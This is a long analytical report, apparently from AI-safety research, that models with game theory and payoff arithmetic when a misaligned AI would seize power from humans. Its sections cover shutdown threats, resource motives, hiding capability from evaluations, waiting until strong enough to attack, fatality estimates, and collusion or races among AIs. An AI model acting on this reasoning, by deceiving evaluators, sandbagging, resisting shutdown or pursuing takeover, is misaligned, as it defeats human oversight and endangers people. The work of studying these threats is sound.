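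Historians can search archives for what leaders privately believed, but an AI's motives may be harder to discover. The philosopher Simon Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems are hard to interpret and may behave unexpectedly outside the environments where people test them. An AI with a resource motive would also benefit from appearing merely frightened, because humans might then relax their defences.

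Fear of rival systems may be the hardest form of the threat motive to relieve. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion if they could be secure, but other factors prevent this. In the most extreme case, a state feels threatened by the mere existence of others. An AI that feared only arbitrary shutdown might be satisfied by better rules, but one that feared rivals would still be threatened by humans who promised never to switch it off if they could still build a rival.

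### Trust or pre-emption in Saklakov's game

The claim that no stable peace can exist unless the AI would lose by fighting rests on these payoffs in Saklakov's two-player game:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | Both do well | The AI takes over, with disastrous results for humans |
| Humans pre-empt | Humans lose the AI's benefits, and the AI gets nothing | Both suffer from open conflict |

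An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Trust and cooperation are stable only if the AI would lose by fighting, since otherwise it could exploit humans' trust.

Human defences that make war worse for the AI than peace do not guarantee peace. Saklakov compares the situation to an assurance game, in which mutual attack can also be stable because neither side wants to be the only one to hold back. Goldstein gives numbers for a similar game, in which two sides choose between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

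Saklakov's claim is also weaker for the threat motive than it first appears. Saklakov calculates the AI's gain from fighting using a fixed shutdown risk, *p*, which the AI faces even while humans trust it. But trusting the AI means leaving it on. If humans never shut down an AI they trusted, *p* would be zero, and the AI would never gain from takeover in this model. Trust and cooperation would then be stable for every AI in the model, however patient.

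An AI with a resource motive would still have a reason to disempower humans who trusted it completely. If an attempt were certain to succeed and reduced its reward by 10*r*, the AI would fight whenever it expected to gain more than about 11% in reward. Saklakov's conclusion therefore fits an AI that wants human resources and can easily take them. It also applies to an AI with only the threat motive if humans who trust it today might still shut it down later.

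If takeover could fail, humans could also make fighting a bad choice for the AI by improving their defences, without changing what it wants. Saklakov agrees that institutional controls could make confrontation unattractive, because it would probably fail or the AI would lose too much. Peace would then depend on the defences keeping pace with the AI, whereas an AI that disliked taking power would remain peaceful even if they fell behind.

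In Saklakov's game, each side knows the other's incentives, so humans never shut down a harmless AI by mistake or trust a dangerous one. If the AI's motive were hidden, humans could make either error. Inspection would help if it showed what the AI was doing, although a misaligned AI with hidden goals would still be at risk. The game also has only one round, and Jervis suggests that breaking a large transaction into smaller ones makes cooperation easier. Humans could give an AI limited responsibilities and extend them as it behaved well, so that neither side staked everything on one decision. But an ambitious AI might behave well in every early round and attack once it had enough access to win.

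### What credible restraint requires

Conditional shutdown can work only if the AI believes that humans won't switch it off if it complies. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar problem between states: how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it could not, a rival might attack before the United States gained that power. Their analysis shows what makes a promise from a dangerous party believable, though it does not cover promises to AIs.

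They identify two reasons a promise may not last. In the "power shift" problem, a promise that suits a state today may no longer suit it once it becomes much stronger. Similarly, a developer that depends on one AI has a good reason to keep it running, but that reason may disappear when a better model is ready. In the "type shift" problem, the people or their intentions change. A new chief executive or government might not feel bound by a predecessor's promise to an AI.

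Spending money to show good intentions does little to overcome either obstacle. Patell and Guest explain that an aggressive state would spend just as much to avoid being attacked, then do as it liked once it was strong enough. Likewise, a developer that planned to retire an AI next year could spend generously on reassuring it until then.

A promise is more credible if breaking it would harm whoever made it. A public commitment can put a government's reputation at risk, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. A promise to an AI might be even easier to break, since much of the public could welcome the AI's shutdown.

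Collateral does not rely on public anger. For example, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many AI chips in a territory it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the territory's authorities could seize or destroy the chips. A similar arrangement with an AI would need a collateral holder that both sides trusted, and one run by humans might side with other humans.

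The most ambitious option is to remove humans' ability to break the promise. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that could respond to aggression but could not launch a first strike. A shutdown system that worked only after specified misconduct would be similar. But the AI would have to verify that humans had no other way to stop it, which is difficult because it requires proving that something does not exist. Humans would also take a serious risk, because an AI might find a harmful plan that the specification had missed. Until humans can judge an AI's conduct reliably, a completely binding promise could be more dangerous than the threat motive it removes.

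However, promises may not need to be completely binding. Patell and Guest argue that uncertainty makes restraint easier, because a rival that isn't sure it faces a deadly threat may need only some extra reassurance not to attack. Better human defences also reduce how fully the AI has to believe the promise. An AI with only the threat motive and an even chance of success would cooperate at any shutdown risk below about 1.5% per step. If protection cut its chance of success to 20%, it would cooperate at any risk below about 9%.

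## How the AI's capability changes each motive

As an AI becomes more capable, a takeover is more likely to succeed and the AI loses less in the attempt, so a weaker motive is enough for it to try. Once people can no longer harm the AI, it no longer has a threat-driven motive to disempower them, but it may still want their resources.

### Three levels of capability

With γ at 0.99, the combined formula gives these results for an AI that would probably lose a conflict with humans, one that might win, and one that humans cannot hurt:

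| | Would probably lose | Might win | Humans cannot hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *s* | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Shutdown risk per step, *p* | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| One-off cost of an attempt, *C* | 10*r* | 10*r* | 0 |
| Value of leaving humans in charge | 50.25*r* | 50.25*r* | 100*r* |
| Value of attempting a takeover that brings no extra resources | 9.8*r* | 59.3*r* | 99*r* |
| Is the threat motive enough alone? | No | Yes | No, because no threat remains |
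| Extra reward needed if the AI has only the resource motive | 456% | 59% | 1% |

The AI that would probably lose gives up about 40*r* by attacking. For an AI with a 70% chance of success, the same shutdown risk makes attacking worth about 9*r* more than cooperating, so it would attack even if it wanted nothing humans had.

The AI that humans cannot hurt would need a resource gain of just over 1% to make up for the one step's reward it lost while taking over. If the takeover took a tenth as long, a gain of about 0.1% would be enough, and an AI that could take over without interrupting its work would do so for any gain.

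The threat motive determines whether an AI attacks only while humans threaten it but it could still defeat them. As the AI becomes more capable, it needs less expected gain for resources alone to justify an attack. An AI that would probably lose must expect more than five times its present reward, while a small gain is enough for one that is sure to win.

### An AI that would probably lose

Shulman points out that a weaker AI has less reason to fight as well as less chance of winning, and this matters most for an AI with poor odds. Cutting *s* from 0.7 to 0.2 lowers the value of an attempt by 49.5*r*. At *s* = 0.2, even an AI trying to escape a 1% shutdown risk would attack only if it expected about three times its present reward.

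Even a weak AI might attempt a takeover if it had almost nothing to lose. If it knew that humans would switch it off after the current step, cooperating would be worth only *r*, and it would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above about 11%. A scheduled retirement could therefore provoke a weak AI that regards being off as a loss.

An AI that expects to grow stronger can also wait before attacking. Suppose its chance of success would rise from 20% to 90% over the next 20 steps, while the shutdown risk stays at 1%. Cooperating for those 20 steps and then attacking is worth about 70*r*, compared with 50.25*r* for cooperating permanently and 9.8*r* for attacking now. Good behaviour from a weak AI is therefore poor evidence that it has neither motive.

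Humans could respond by testing how capable the AI has become, but the tests may give it a reason to hide its capability. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses a game in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. The AI can pretend to be weaker, and an evaluation detects the pretence with some probability. The AI pretends if it gives up less by doing so than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 50*r* and the evaluation detects 40% of pretenders, the AI pretends whenever it gives up less than 30*r* by doing so.

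When this condition holds and highly capable AIs are fairly rare, all of them hide their capability in the equilibria Mohseni considers, whatever their goals. Even a well-meaning AI hides it if it values continuing its work. The evaluation therefore reveals nothing about capability, and hiding is not evidence of misalignment. Mohseni recommends that humans not base the decision to halt an AI on capability alone. In this report's terms, a rule that halts AIs for being highly capable gives all such AIs a threat motive, including those that want nothing humans have.

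### An AI that might win

Goldstein limits his analysis of war between humans and AI to a wide "middle" range of capability. Systems in this range have roughly human-level power and can carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or biological terrorism, but fighting is a difficult decision for them. Much stronger systems would not need strategy, just as a person who steps on an anthill does not consider how the ants will respond. Much weaker ones might have goals that conflict with humans' but would pose little risk.

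The threat motive is strongest in this range, because humans can still do the AI great harm and the AI has a real chance of stopping them. Human choices also matter most here, because a promise, a better defence or a false alarm can change whether the AI attacks. None of these would affect an AI that was certain to lose or certain to win.

A weaker AI is less likely to start a conflict, for the reasons Shulman gives, but if it did start one, the conflict could be deadlier. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that killing is a more plausible route to victory for weak AIs. This is compatible with Shulman's view because it concerns what an AI might do after starting a conflict, not whether it would start one.

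A moderately capable AI might also gain only partial control, for example over some countries but not others. The people outside its control would still threaten it, and it might kill them to keep what it had gained. But it might need human allies while it consolidated its position, and Redwood Research's Greenblatt thinks this could give it a practical reason to kill fewer people.

### An AI that humans cannot hurt

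The threat humans pose to an AI depends on how much damage they can do relative to what the AI can produce. If they can destroy ten power stations, an AI with twenty would lose half of them, while an AI with ten thousand would lose only 0.1%. The threat can shrink even while human weapons improve, as long as the AI's economy grows faster.

Mohseni uses this idea to ask when an AI that doesn't care about humans would leave them as well off as they were before AI existed. In the model, humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Humans have two kinds of leverage:

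- *Dependence* is the share of the AI's output that it would lose without human labour and institutions.
- *Damage* is the output that humans could destroy if bargaining broke down, as a share of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

The AI accepts a deal that leaves humans as well off as before only if dependence and damage together exceed the share of resources that humans need to stay that well off. Suppose they need 10% of the resources, dependence is 6% and damage is 7%. The total is 13%, so an acceptable deal may exist. If the AI's output then grows tenfold while humans can destroy no more than before, damage falls to 0.7%. The total is now 6.7%, so the AI will not accept any deal that gives humans the 10% they need.

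Humans' ability to hurt an AI gives it a reason to disempower them if they might use that ability arbitrarily. In Mohseni's model, the ability instead protects humans, because they use it only if the two sides fail to agree. Once an AI is so capable that humans can no longer hurt it, it loses both the threat-driven motive to disempower them and the fear of punishment. How it treats them then depends mainly on how much it values what they own and whether it cares about them at all.

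The resource motive is most dangerous after an AI has become safe from humans but before it has spread beyond Earth. During that period, nearly everything it could use belongs to someone, so taking over would bring it far more than the 1% it needs. If it had already enclosed the Sun, the sunlight that falls on Earth would add less than a billionth to its energy. It would then have little to gain from humans, though it might still take what they had if doing so didn't interrupt its other activities.

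Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a greedy superintelligence that no one could punish might leave people something. If it took everything they produced, they would have neither the means nor a reason to produce as much again. A patient AI might therefore gain more by taking a share every year, like a dictator who wants a prosperous country to tax.

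Suppose the AI could seize goods worth 100 this year and 10 in every later year, or collect a tax of 40 every year. Choosing the tax means giving up 60 this year to gain 30 in each later year. Under Thompson's condition, the AI prefers the tax if its discount factor is at least two thirds, meaning that it values goods next year at least two thirds as much as the same goods now. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan, but warns that developers who build short-sighted AIs could make robbery more likely.

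That reverses the effect of impatience in the takeover formula. Impatience could make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI is less willing to give up reward now to gain power later. But it could also make the aftermath worse, because once the AI has power, impatience makes it more willing to ruin people who would have been worth more to it alive and productive.

Thompson's argument depends on the AI having no better use for what humans occupy. If the AI in the example could replace the people it robbed with machines that produced 50 a year on the same land, robbery would yield 100 this year and 50 in every later year. That is more than the tax in every year, so even a very patient AI would gain more from robbery. Thompson replies to a similar worry that, because of comparative advantage, the AI might leave simple work to humans since its own time is worth more. As with Yudkowsky's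 Freedonia, this shows that human work would be useful, but not that it would be worth more than the land and energy people need to do it.

Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough to live on, which would leave little to steal. If the AI wanted more, it would have to pay in advance for goods people had not yet made. An AI too impatient to do that would ignore people. This strategy might protect future harvests and manufactured goods, but not land or sunlight, which exist whether or not anyone works.

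Even where Thompson is right, the AI rules, and the people it taxes can never remove or influence it. The argument is a reason to expect that people would survive, perhaps in some comfort, but remain permanently disempowered.

As an AI becomes more capable, the threat of a rival system is the last to fade. An AI with a copy beyond its developers' reach may no longer need to fear being shut down, and a strong enough AI may no longer need to fear armies, but humans might still build a rival that threatens it. In this respect humans differ from the ants in Goldstein's analogy, which cannot build anything that would threaten the person stepping on them.

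A small chance that humans will build a rival AI would restore the threat motive. Suppose humans can no longer hurt the AI themselves, takeover is certain to succeed, and the AI wants nothing they hold. The AI would still take over if the chance of a rival displacing it were above about one in 9,800 per step. The zero shutdown risk in the table is therefore realistic only for an AI that is safe from both humans and anything they could build.

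An AI gets closer to that position as its lead over any newcomer grows. An AI with machines throughout the solar system might contain a new superintelligence that runs in a single data centre without much trouble. But even a long lead might not be enough if the newcomer could improve very quickly.

### Keeping away from humans

An AI that fears humans might leave instead of attacking them. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that Saklakov's model and similar ones treat Earth as the only place where an AI could gain resources and security. Machines do not need air, drinking water or a mild climate. They could cooperate with humans while building an industrial base elsewhere, then depend less and less on Earth.

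Potapov's example is Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in its atmosphere and ice, useful metals in its rock, and plausible sources of nuclear fuel. A base there would at first have to import precision parts and specialised tools from Earth. Potapov thinks the base would need decades to a century to become independent, even with much better robotics than today's.

This would change the terms of Saklakov's model over time. While the AI needs parts from Earth, a war would cut off its supplies, so *C* is high and cooperation is more rewarding. Humans can still shut it down at this stage. As it moves its computers and factories off the planet, *p* falls towards zero without a war. Potapov describes these changes but does not calculate their effect.

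The formula can give a rough idea of their size. For the AI that might win, an immediate takeover attempt is worth 59.3*r*. Suppose it could instead become completely safe by cooperating for 50 steps while it built a base, with a 1% shutdown risk at each step and no reward lost to construction. Leaving in this way is worth about 68*r*, and it remains better than takeover if construction takes at most 84 steps.

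Human fear could undo this advantage. If people saw the base as preparation for an attack and raised the shutdown risk to 2% during its construction, the plan would be worth only about 48*r*, and takeover would again be the better choice. Potapov acknowledges that humans may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove that it won't exploit their trust. Long space missions would also require looser supervision, so humans would have to give up some control before they knew how the AI would use its independence.

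Moving away from Earth weakens an AI's threat motive more reliably than its resource motive. An AI with factories on Mars would no longer have to fear humans shutting it down, but one that was indifferent to humans would still want Earth's matter and energy if they were worth more than the effort of taking them. Some threat would also remain, because humans could still build a rival AI. Even a peaceful departure might leave people with no say in what happened beyond Earth, as in Bales's example of humans who keep their planet while AI systems settle the galaxy.

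Relations between species suggest a more general reason to expect peace. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. They mostly avoid jellyfish, because swimming elsewhere is easier than exterminating them. People ignore most plankton. Better technology would make jellyfish easier to kill, but also easier to avoid. We therefore can't predict from capability alone whether a powerful agent will attack, and a misaligned AI might mostly cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them.

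The comparison with jellyfish is a good reply to anyone who infers hostility from power alone, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would be peaceful. People can safely leave jellyfish alone because jellyfish can't build anything more dangerous than themselves. Humans could, so an AI might take a risk by leaving them alone. An AI that ignored humans could also harm them unintentionally, as people have harmed many rainforest species.

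Cooperation based on need may also end when the need does. Mohseni points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had performed. Some unequal partnerships survive because the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, as with farm animals, but few people would want humanity to survive that way.

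Mohseni agrees that an AI able to get everything it wanted without touching what people own could leave them as well off as before. But such an AI could also harm people without violence. If it outbid them for land, energy and materials, they might lose their livelihoods through legal transactions, and an AI with an open-ended goal would keep buying.

### How many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Redwood Research's Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power. He calls the subject very speculative and his notes low-effort, but he separates the causes of death, which most other estimates do not. His count includes any change to people that they would consider as bad as death, such as rewiring their brains without consent.

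| Cause | Expected share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% | 5% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | A small share, with an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| All causes together | About 50% | About 25% |

Deaths from the takeover include those from failed attempts and from efforts to keep power afterwards. Greenblatt says they could amount to most of humanity or almost no one, so his 25% is an average over very different outcomes. Training could also make an AI want to kill people, because humans feature so heavily in the data that it might form strong preferences about them. He considers this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people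 now alive.

Slight concern for humans protects them from industrial expansion because sparing them takes a tiny share of the resources the AI could eventually reach. During a takeover, sparing them may lower the AI's chance of success, which is a far greater loss. Suppose mass killing would raise that chance from 70% to 80%. An AI that values human survival at one billionth of everything it hopes to gain would give up at most a one-in-a-billion chance of success to avoid the killing. To give up ten percentage points, it would have to value human survival at about a tenth of everything it hopes to gain.

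If an AI is certain to win, mass killing would not improve its chances, so even a slight concern for people could protect them during the takeover as well as afterwards. Greenblatt likewise expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger fraction of people while seizing control. Among AIs capable of taking over, greater capability therefore makes the takeover itself less deadly and leaves industrial expansion as the main danger to people's lives.

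John Clark Levin expects far more deaths if AI takes over, about 89% of humanity, and thinks few outcomes lie between a small death toll and extinction. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill no one, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Human defences might similarly hold or fail almost completely. For example, hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of capacity, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

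Levin's overall forecast gives a 29% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone or leave only a tiny group in captivity, an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%. His 89% figure can be reproduced by counting only the first two outcomes as takeovers and assuming that about half of humanity dies in the second. If he calculated it that way, his figure excludes takeovers that kill very few people, while Greenblatt's includes them. Part of the gap between their figures may therefore come from different definitions of takeover.

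Greenblatt and Levin's remaining disagreement is largely about whether people would resist. Greenblatt's intermediate outcomes require an AI that cares enough to keep some humans alive but not enough to protect the rest from its industry. Levin expects people to fight back, which would give even an AI willing to let them live a reason to exterminate them. That seems likely for a moderately powerful AI, but it is less convincing for one that humans cannot hurt, because such an AI could ignore or contain their resistance without killing them.

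Levin also doubts that an AI would calculate so carefully. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or openly malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill people even when sparing them would take almost nothing, so its strength and its slight concern for them would not reliably predict its behavior.

A commenter beneath *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, then lowered it to around 20%. In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at closer to 50% than 99%. None of these figures is based on data about AI takeovers, and the comparison between causes is probably more useful than the totals. Greenblatt notes that if there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that one of them would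 benefit from mass deaths, for instance from a pandemic. Precautions against such attacks could save many lives even if an AI still took over eventually.

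## How other AIs change each motive

Keeping humans alive would delay an AI that already controlled the world by about a month, and it would lose almost nothing by waiting. If two AIs were competing, that month might decide which of them won. But a second AI could also protect humans by making it too dangerous for the first to attack them.

### Races between AIs

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover. In his reply to Soares, he argues that growing a few days faster hardly changes the total resources AIs will eventually have, but can give one AI a much larger share. He considers such conflict a more likely cause of human deaths than killings by weak AIs during a takeover, or AI preferences that are incompatible with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre. He thinks deaths from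 complete indifference are possible, but less likely than any of these.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would make any fight over resources short.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research names an industrial race between AIs as one reason that AIs' slight concern for humans might not be enough to save them. Sparing humans could use a substantial share of the resources of any one AI that tried it alone, even though it would use almost none of the resources of AIs as a whole.

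For example, suppose two AIs, A and B, have equally large industries that double every month, and they will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to the size of their industries. Each values human survival at one billionth of everything it could reach. Keeping Earth liveable would set an AI's industry back by a month. If either AI refuses to wait, its industry ruins the climate and humans die, even if the other waits.

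If either AI were alone, it would spare humans, because a month's delay would lose it only about one part in 60 billion. In a race, the outcomes are:

| | B waits | B does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 1/2, B gets 1/2, humans live | A gets 1/3, B gets 2/3, humans die |
| A does not wait | A gets 2/3, B gets 1/3, humans die | A gets 1/2, B gets 1/2, humans die |

Whatever AI B does, AI A gets a sixth of the universe more by not waiting, which is about ten billion times what it would lose from the same delay if it were alone. B has the same incentive, so neither spares humans. Both would have preferred to wait together, because they would have had the same shares as they get by not waiting, and humans would have lived.

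A shorter delay wouldn't change this, because even a three-day lead would raise an AI's share by about 1.7 percentage points, a gain it would value roughly 17 million times as much as humans. It also wouldn't help much if each AI watched the other and abandoned restraint as soon as the other did, since a lead of a fiftieth of a second would still be worth more to either of them than human survival. Slight concern for humans would be enough to protect them only if one AI's industry were about a billion times larger than the other's, or if the two had already settled who would get which galaxies.

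Greenblatt notes that even if some AIs did not want to grow quickly, a fast expansion would still happen unless the AIs agreed to prevent it or fought the ones that wanted it.

### Resources for protection against a rival

An AI in a race may want more resources only because it fears what its rival would do with a larger share. Its motive for disempowering humans is still resource-driven, like that of an AI that wants their steel to build a wall against other AIs, but its fear of the rival determines how strong that motive is. Humans may therefore lose their resources even if they threaten no one, and disarming would not help them.

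Satiable goals offer less protection when a rival AI is a threat. An AI might have all the electricity it wants and face no danger from humans, but have a 1% chance per step of losing everything to a rival. In the combined formula, leaving humans in charge is worth 50.25*r* to this AI. If seizing human hardware would cut the risk to 0.1%, and the attempt would reduce its reward by 10*r*, the AI would try if its chance of success were above about 67%, even though it wants nothing more for its own use. Renting the hardware might protect it just as well, provided humans did not rent the same amount to the rival.

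A rival also makes waiting more dangerous. Saklakov suggests that if there were two misaligned AIs, one might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other. The earlier AI, whose chance of success would rise to 90% over 20 steps, would still do best to wait if its present chance were 50%, because attacking immediately would be worth 39.5*r* and waiting about 70*r*. But if there were also a 5% chance per step that a rival would take over first and leave it with nothing, waiting would be worth only about 30*r*, and the AI would attack at once. Humans would face an attack sooner, but it would be less likely to succeed.

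### Other AIs as a restraint

An AI that humans can't hurt may still have to fear other AIs. If it had nothing to fear, a gain of about 1% in resources would be enough to make disempowering humans worthwhile. If there were a 5% chance that other AIs would destroy it for doing so, the gain would have to be more than 6%, and at a 20% chance, more than 26%. Other AIs could therefore replace some of the deterrence that humans lose as AIs become more capable.

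Other AIs would not have to care about humans to oppose a takeover. An AI that conquered humanity would be stronger afterwards and might attack them next. They might also want to preserve a legal order that protects their own property. Any AI may one day be weaker than newer models, so it has a reason to oppose a rule that lets the strong take what the weak own. Workers who expect to retire have a similar reason to oppose the confiscation of pensions.

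This argument protects humans only if AIs expect that a rule used against humans would later apply to them too. Most AIs would worry about a rule that lets the strong rob the weak, but none of them need worry about a rule that lets machines rob humans, because no AI will ever become human.

Punishment also requires knowing whom to punish. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), users will abandon AI systems that don't cooperate, regulators will reject them, or more cooperative systems will outcompete them. But it adds that this selection produces cooperation only under certain conditions, which AI deployment often fails to meet. Interactions are often anonymous, and developers can retrain a system or deploy it through shells that obscure who is accountable. An AI that could attack through such a shell would have little reason to worry about its reputation.

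In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, and humans may also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

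The calculation assumes that the AIs' values are largely independent. If developers used similar methods and made the same mistake, nearly all the AIs might be misaligned, and having more of them would add little safety. Friendly AIs would also be at a disadvantage in a race. In the example above, an AI's share of the universe fell from half to a third when it waited for humans' sake and its rival did not.

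Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" if the AIs fought long wars. xuenay (2016) raised the same objection to playing AIs off against each other, and thought superintelligent agents would be more likely to manipulate humans than be manipulated by them. Saklakov adds that even two aligned AIs might fight over slight differences in their goals.

Other AIs can restrain the first one only if it does not eliminate them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that it will attack all potential rivals as soon as it can, and they compare how long it needs to prepare the attack with how long the second AI needs to be ready. The first AI ends up alone if

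attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 3 days, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If the attack takes only 6 days, the second AI is still in development when it comes. Developers could make it more likely that several AIs survive by keeping the lag short, but AIs that are close together are also the ones most likely to race.

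Saklakov conjectures that peace among several AIs probably requires every one of them to expect a loss from attacking humans, because a single attacker could draw in all the others. What an AI expects from an attack depends on how the others would respond. If they would defend humans, an AI that would have attacked alone may expect to lose. If they would rush to seize their own share, its attack could start the wider conflict that Saklakov fears.

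### The case that AIs would side with one another

*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* disputes the hope that humans could turn hostile AIs against each other. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) The essay gives several ways AIs with different goals might work together and leave humans out.

One reason AIs might conspire with each other and exclude humans is that good reasoners may come to think alike. If every superintelligence made decisions in much the same way, each could predict what the others would do by examining its own reasoning. An AI that decided to join a conspiracy and divide the gains honestly could then expect the others to do the same, without communicating. Humans reason differently, so they could neither predict the AIs nor take part.

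AIs that could specify their own goals precisely might also agree to build a common successor, whose goals would be a weighted combination of theirs, and hand it their resources. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) attributes to Yudkowsky a similar expectation that AIs would read one another's code and adopt a shared goal that gave each at least as much as it could have won by fighting. Humans couldn't join such an agreement if they could neither state their own values precisely nor check whether the successor shared them. An AI could teach them how, but that would only add another party with a claim on the gains.

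The last argument does not depend on new technology. In the essay's example, a tribe meets explorers from two industrial nations that hate each other, and offers to help one trap the other in return for protection. The two nations' representatives talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and both learn of its plan. The threatened nation makes a better offer than the tribe could, and the two nations divide the territory. The essay concludes that the powerful often combine against the weak because they can negotiate with one another faster and more often, not because they are loyal.

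This is the most plausible of the three arguments because it describes something that has often happened, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A party that negotiates slowly will probably get a bad deal, but small states sometimes find protectors. Shared reasoning and common successors would exclude humans more completely, but those arguments rely on abilities that no one has shown AIs will have.

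Humans might be able to offer an AI more than another AI could. Suppose there are two AIs, A and B, and any two of A, B and humanity could defeat the third. B offers A half of everything for its help against humans, and humans offer A 60% for its help against B. If A trusted both equally, it would side with humans. But if A thinks B is 95% likely to keep its promise and humans only 70% likely, it would side with B, because B's offer is worth 47.5% in expectation and the human offer 42%.

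AIs could restrain one another from disempowering humans, or conspire to do it, without sharing goals. Two AIs that want entirely different things would each rather have half the universe than none, so they can gain from working together unless one wants exactly what the other wants to prevent. People who expect restraint and people who expect conspiracy disagree mainly about who can make binding agreements with whom. A conspiracy requires AIs that can make binding agreements with one another but cannot, or will not, make them with humans. Restraint is more likely if AIs cannot trust one another, because the weaker of two conspirators would have to face the stronger alone once humans were gone, and so might prefer to keep humans as a counterweight. AIs that can make binding agreements might also restrain one another if the agreement they uphold already includes humans.

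One powerful AI that cared about humans could change the outcome by negotiating on their behalf. The argument for a conspiracy assumes no such AI exists.

AIs with slight concern for humans are less likely to kill them, and more likely to keep them alive without power, if the AIs can make binding agreements with each other. In the race, A and B both preferred to wait, and a binding agreement would have let them do so. But the same ability would also let them take control from humans and share it.

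Such a coalition would also have a threat motive. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that once the members had agreed how to divide the available resources, they would not want to divide them again with newcomers. They would all therefore have a reason to stop humans from building another superintelligence.

### What humans could do for a rival

As AIs grow stronger, humans become less dangerous by themselves, but they may still be dangerous as another AI's ally or supplier. Their support matters most when the AIs are almost equally strong. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each have 50 units of military strength and humans have 5. Humans could not defeat either AI, but whichever one they joined would have 55 units against 50. If A had 70 and B had 30, human support would not change which AI was stronger.

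An AI competing with a rival AI would do best to win humans over. But if it expected them to join the rival, it would have a reason to disempower them. This is a threat motive because the AI fears what humans would do, even though the harm would come from the rival. Humans might reduce this motive by staying neutral, but they would have to convince both AIs that they would remain neutral.

Humans would also have to agree among themselves. Saklakov notes that one human group might try to win over an AI out of fear that another group would use AI against them, and that groups could end up bidding for an AI's loyalty. An AI might then protect the humans on its side and disempower those who supplied a rival AI.

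Hardware is harder to classify. If humans would give their data centres to B, A has a threat motive to disempower them. If B would instead seize the data centres, A might want to seize or destroy them first, even if it had no use for them and humans could do nothing to it. Humans might then lose their computers, and perhaps their lives, because they held the hardware. Neither motive quite fits this second case, because A neither wants to use what humans hold nor fears anything they would choose to do.

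Being useful to an AI may protect humans for a time. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes Ethiopian wolves that walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, and the wolves keep other predators away. An AI at war might similarly protect people who ran its power stations or made its chips. But humans could also help a rival AI, whereas the wolves don't have to worry that the monkeys will help a rival pack defeat them. And if an AI relied on human factories, its rival would have a reason to bomb those factories.

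### Attacking first when other AIs may be hidden

An AI may not know about every other AI, since a government could be running one in secret or a company could be about to finish one. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies how unknown parties affect the decision to attack first. It starts from the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation should attack any other civilisation as soon as it detects one.

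In the model, an agent has located another agent nearby. It can strike the other agent at every step while that agent survives, collaborate with it, or do neither. It wants to survive as long as possible, so it judges each option by the number of steps it expects to start alive. No agent can be certain it knows of every other agent nearby. Unobserved agents may attack the first agent, help it, or strike the agent it has located, and their behaviour may depend on which option it chose.

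Suppose one course would give the agent *m* more expected steps than another if no unobserved agent did anything. Let *a* be its chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks or helps it, and *n* the number of steps after the first. Unobserved agents could give the other course an advantage of almost *a*(*n* − 1) steps, for instance by attacking the agent if it takes the first course and helping it if it takes the second. Let *w* be the probability the agent gives to any of them acting. The first course is sure to remain better in expectation, whatever the agent believes about what they would do, only if

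*w* ≤ *m* ÷ (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

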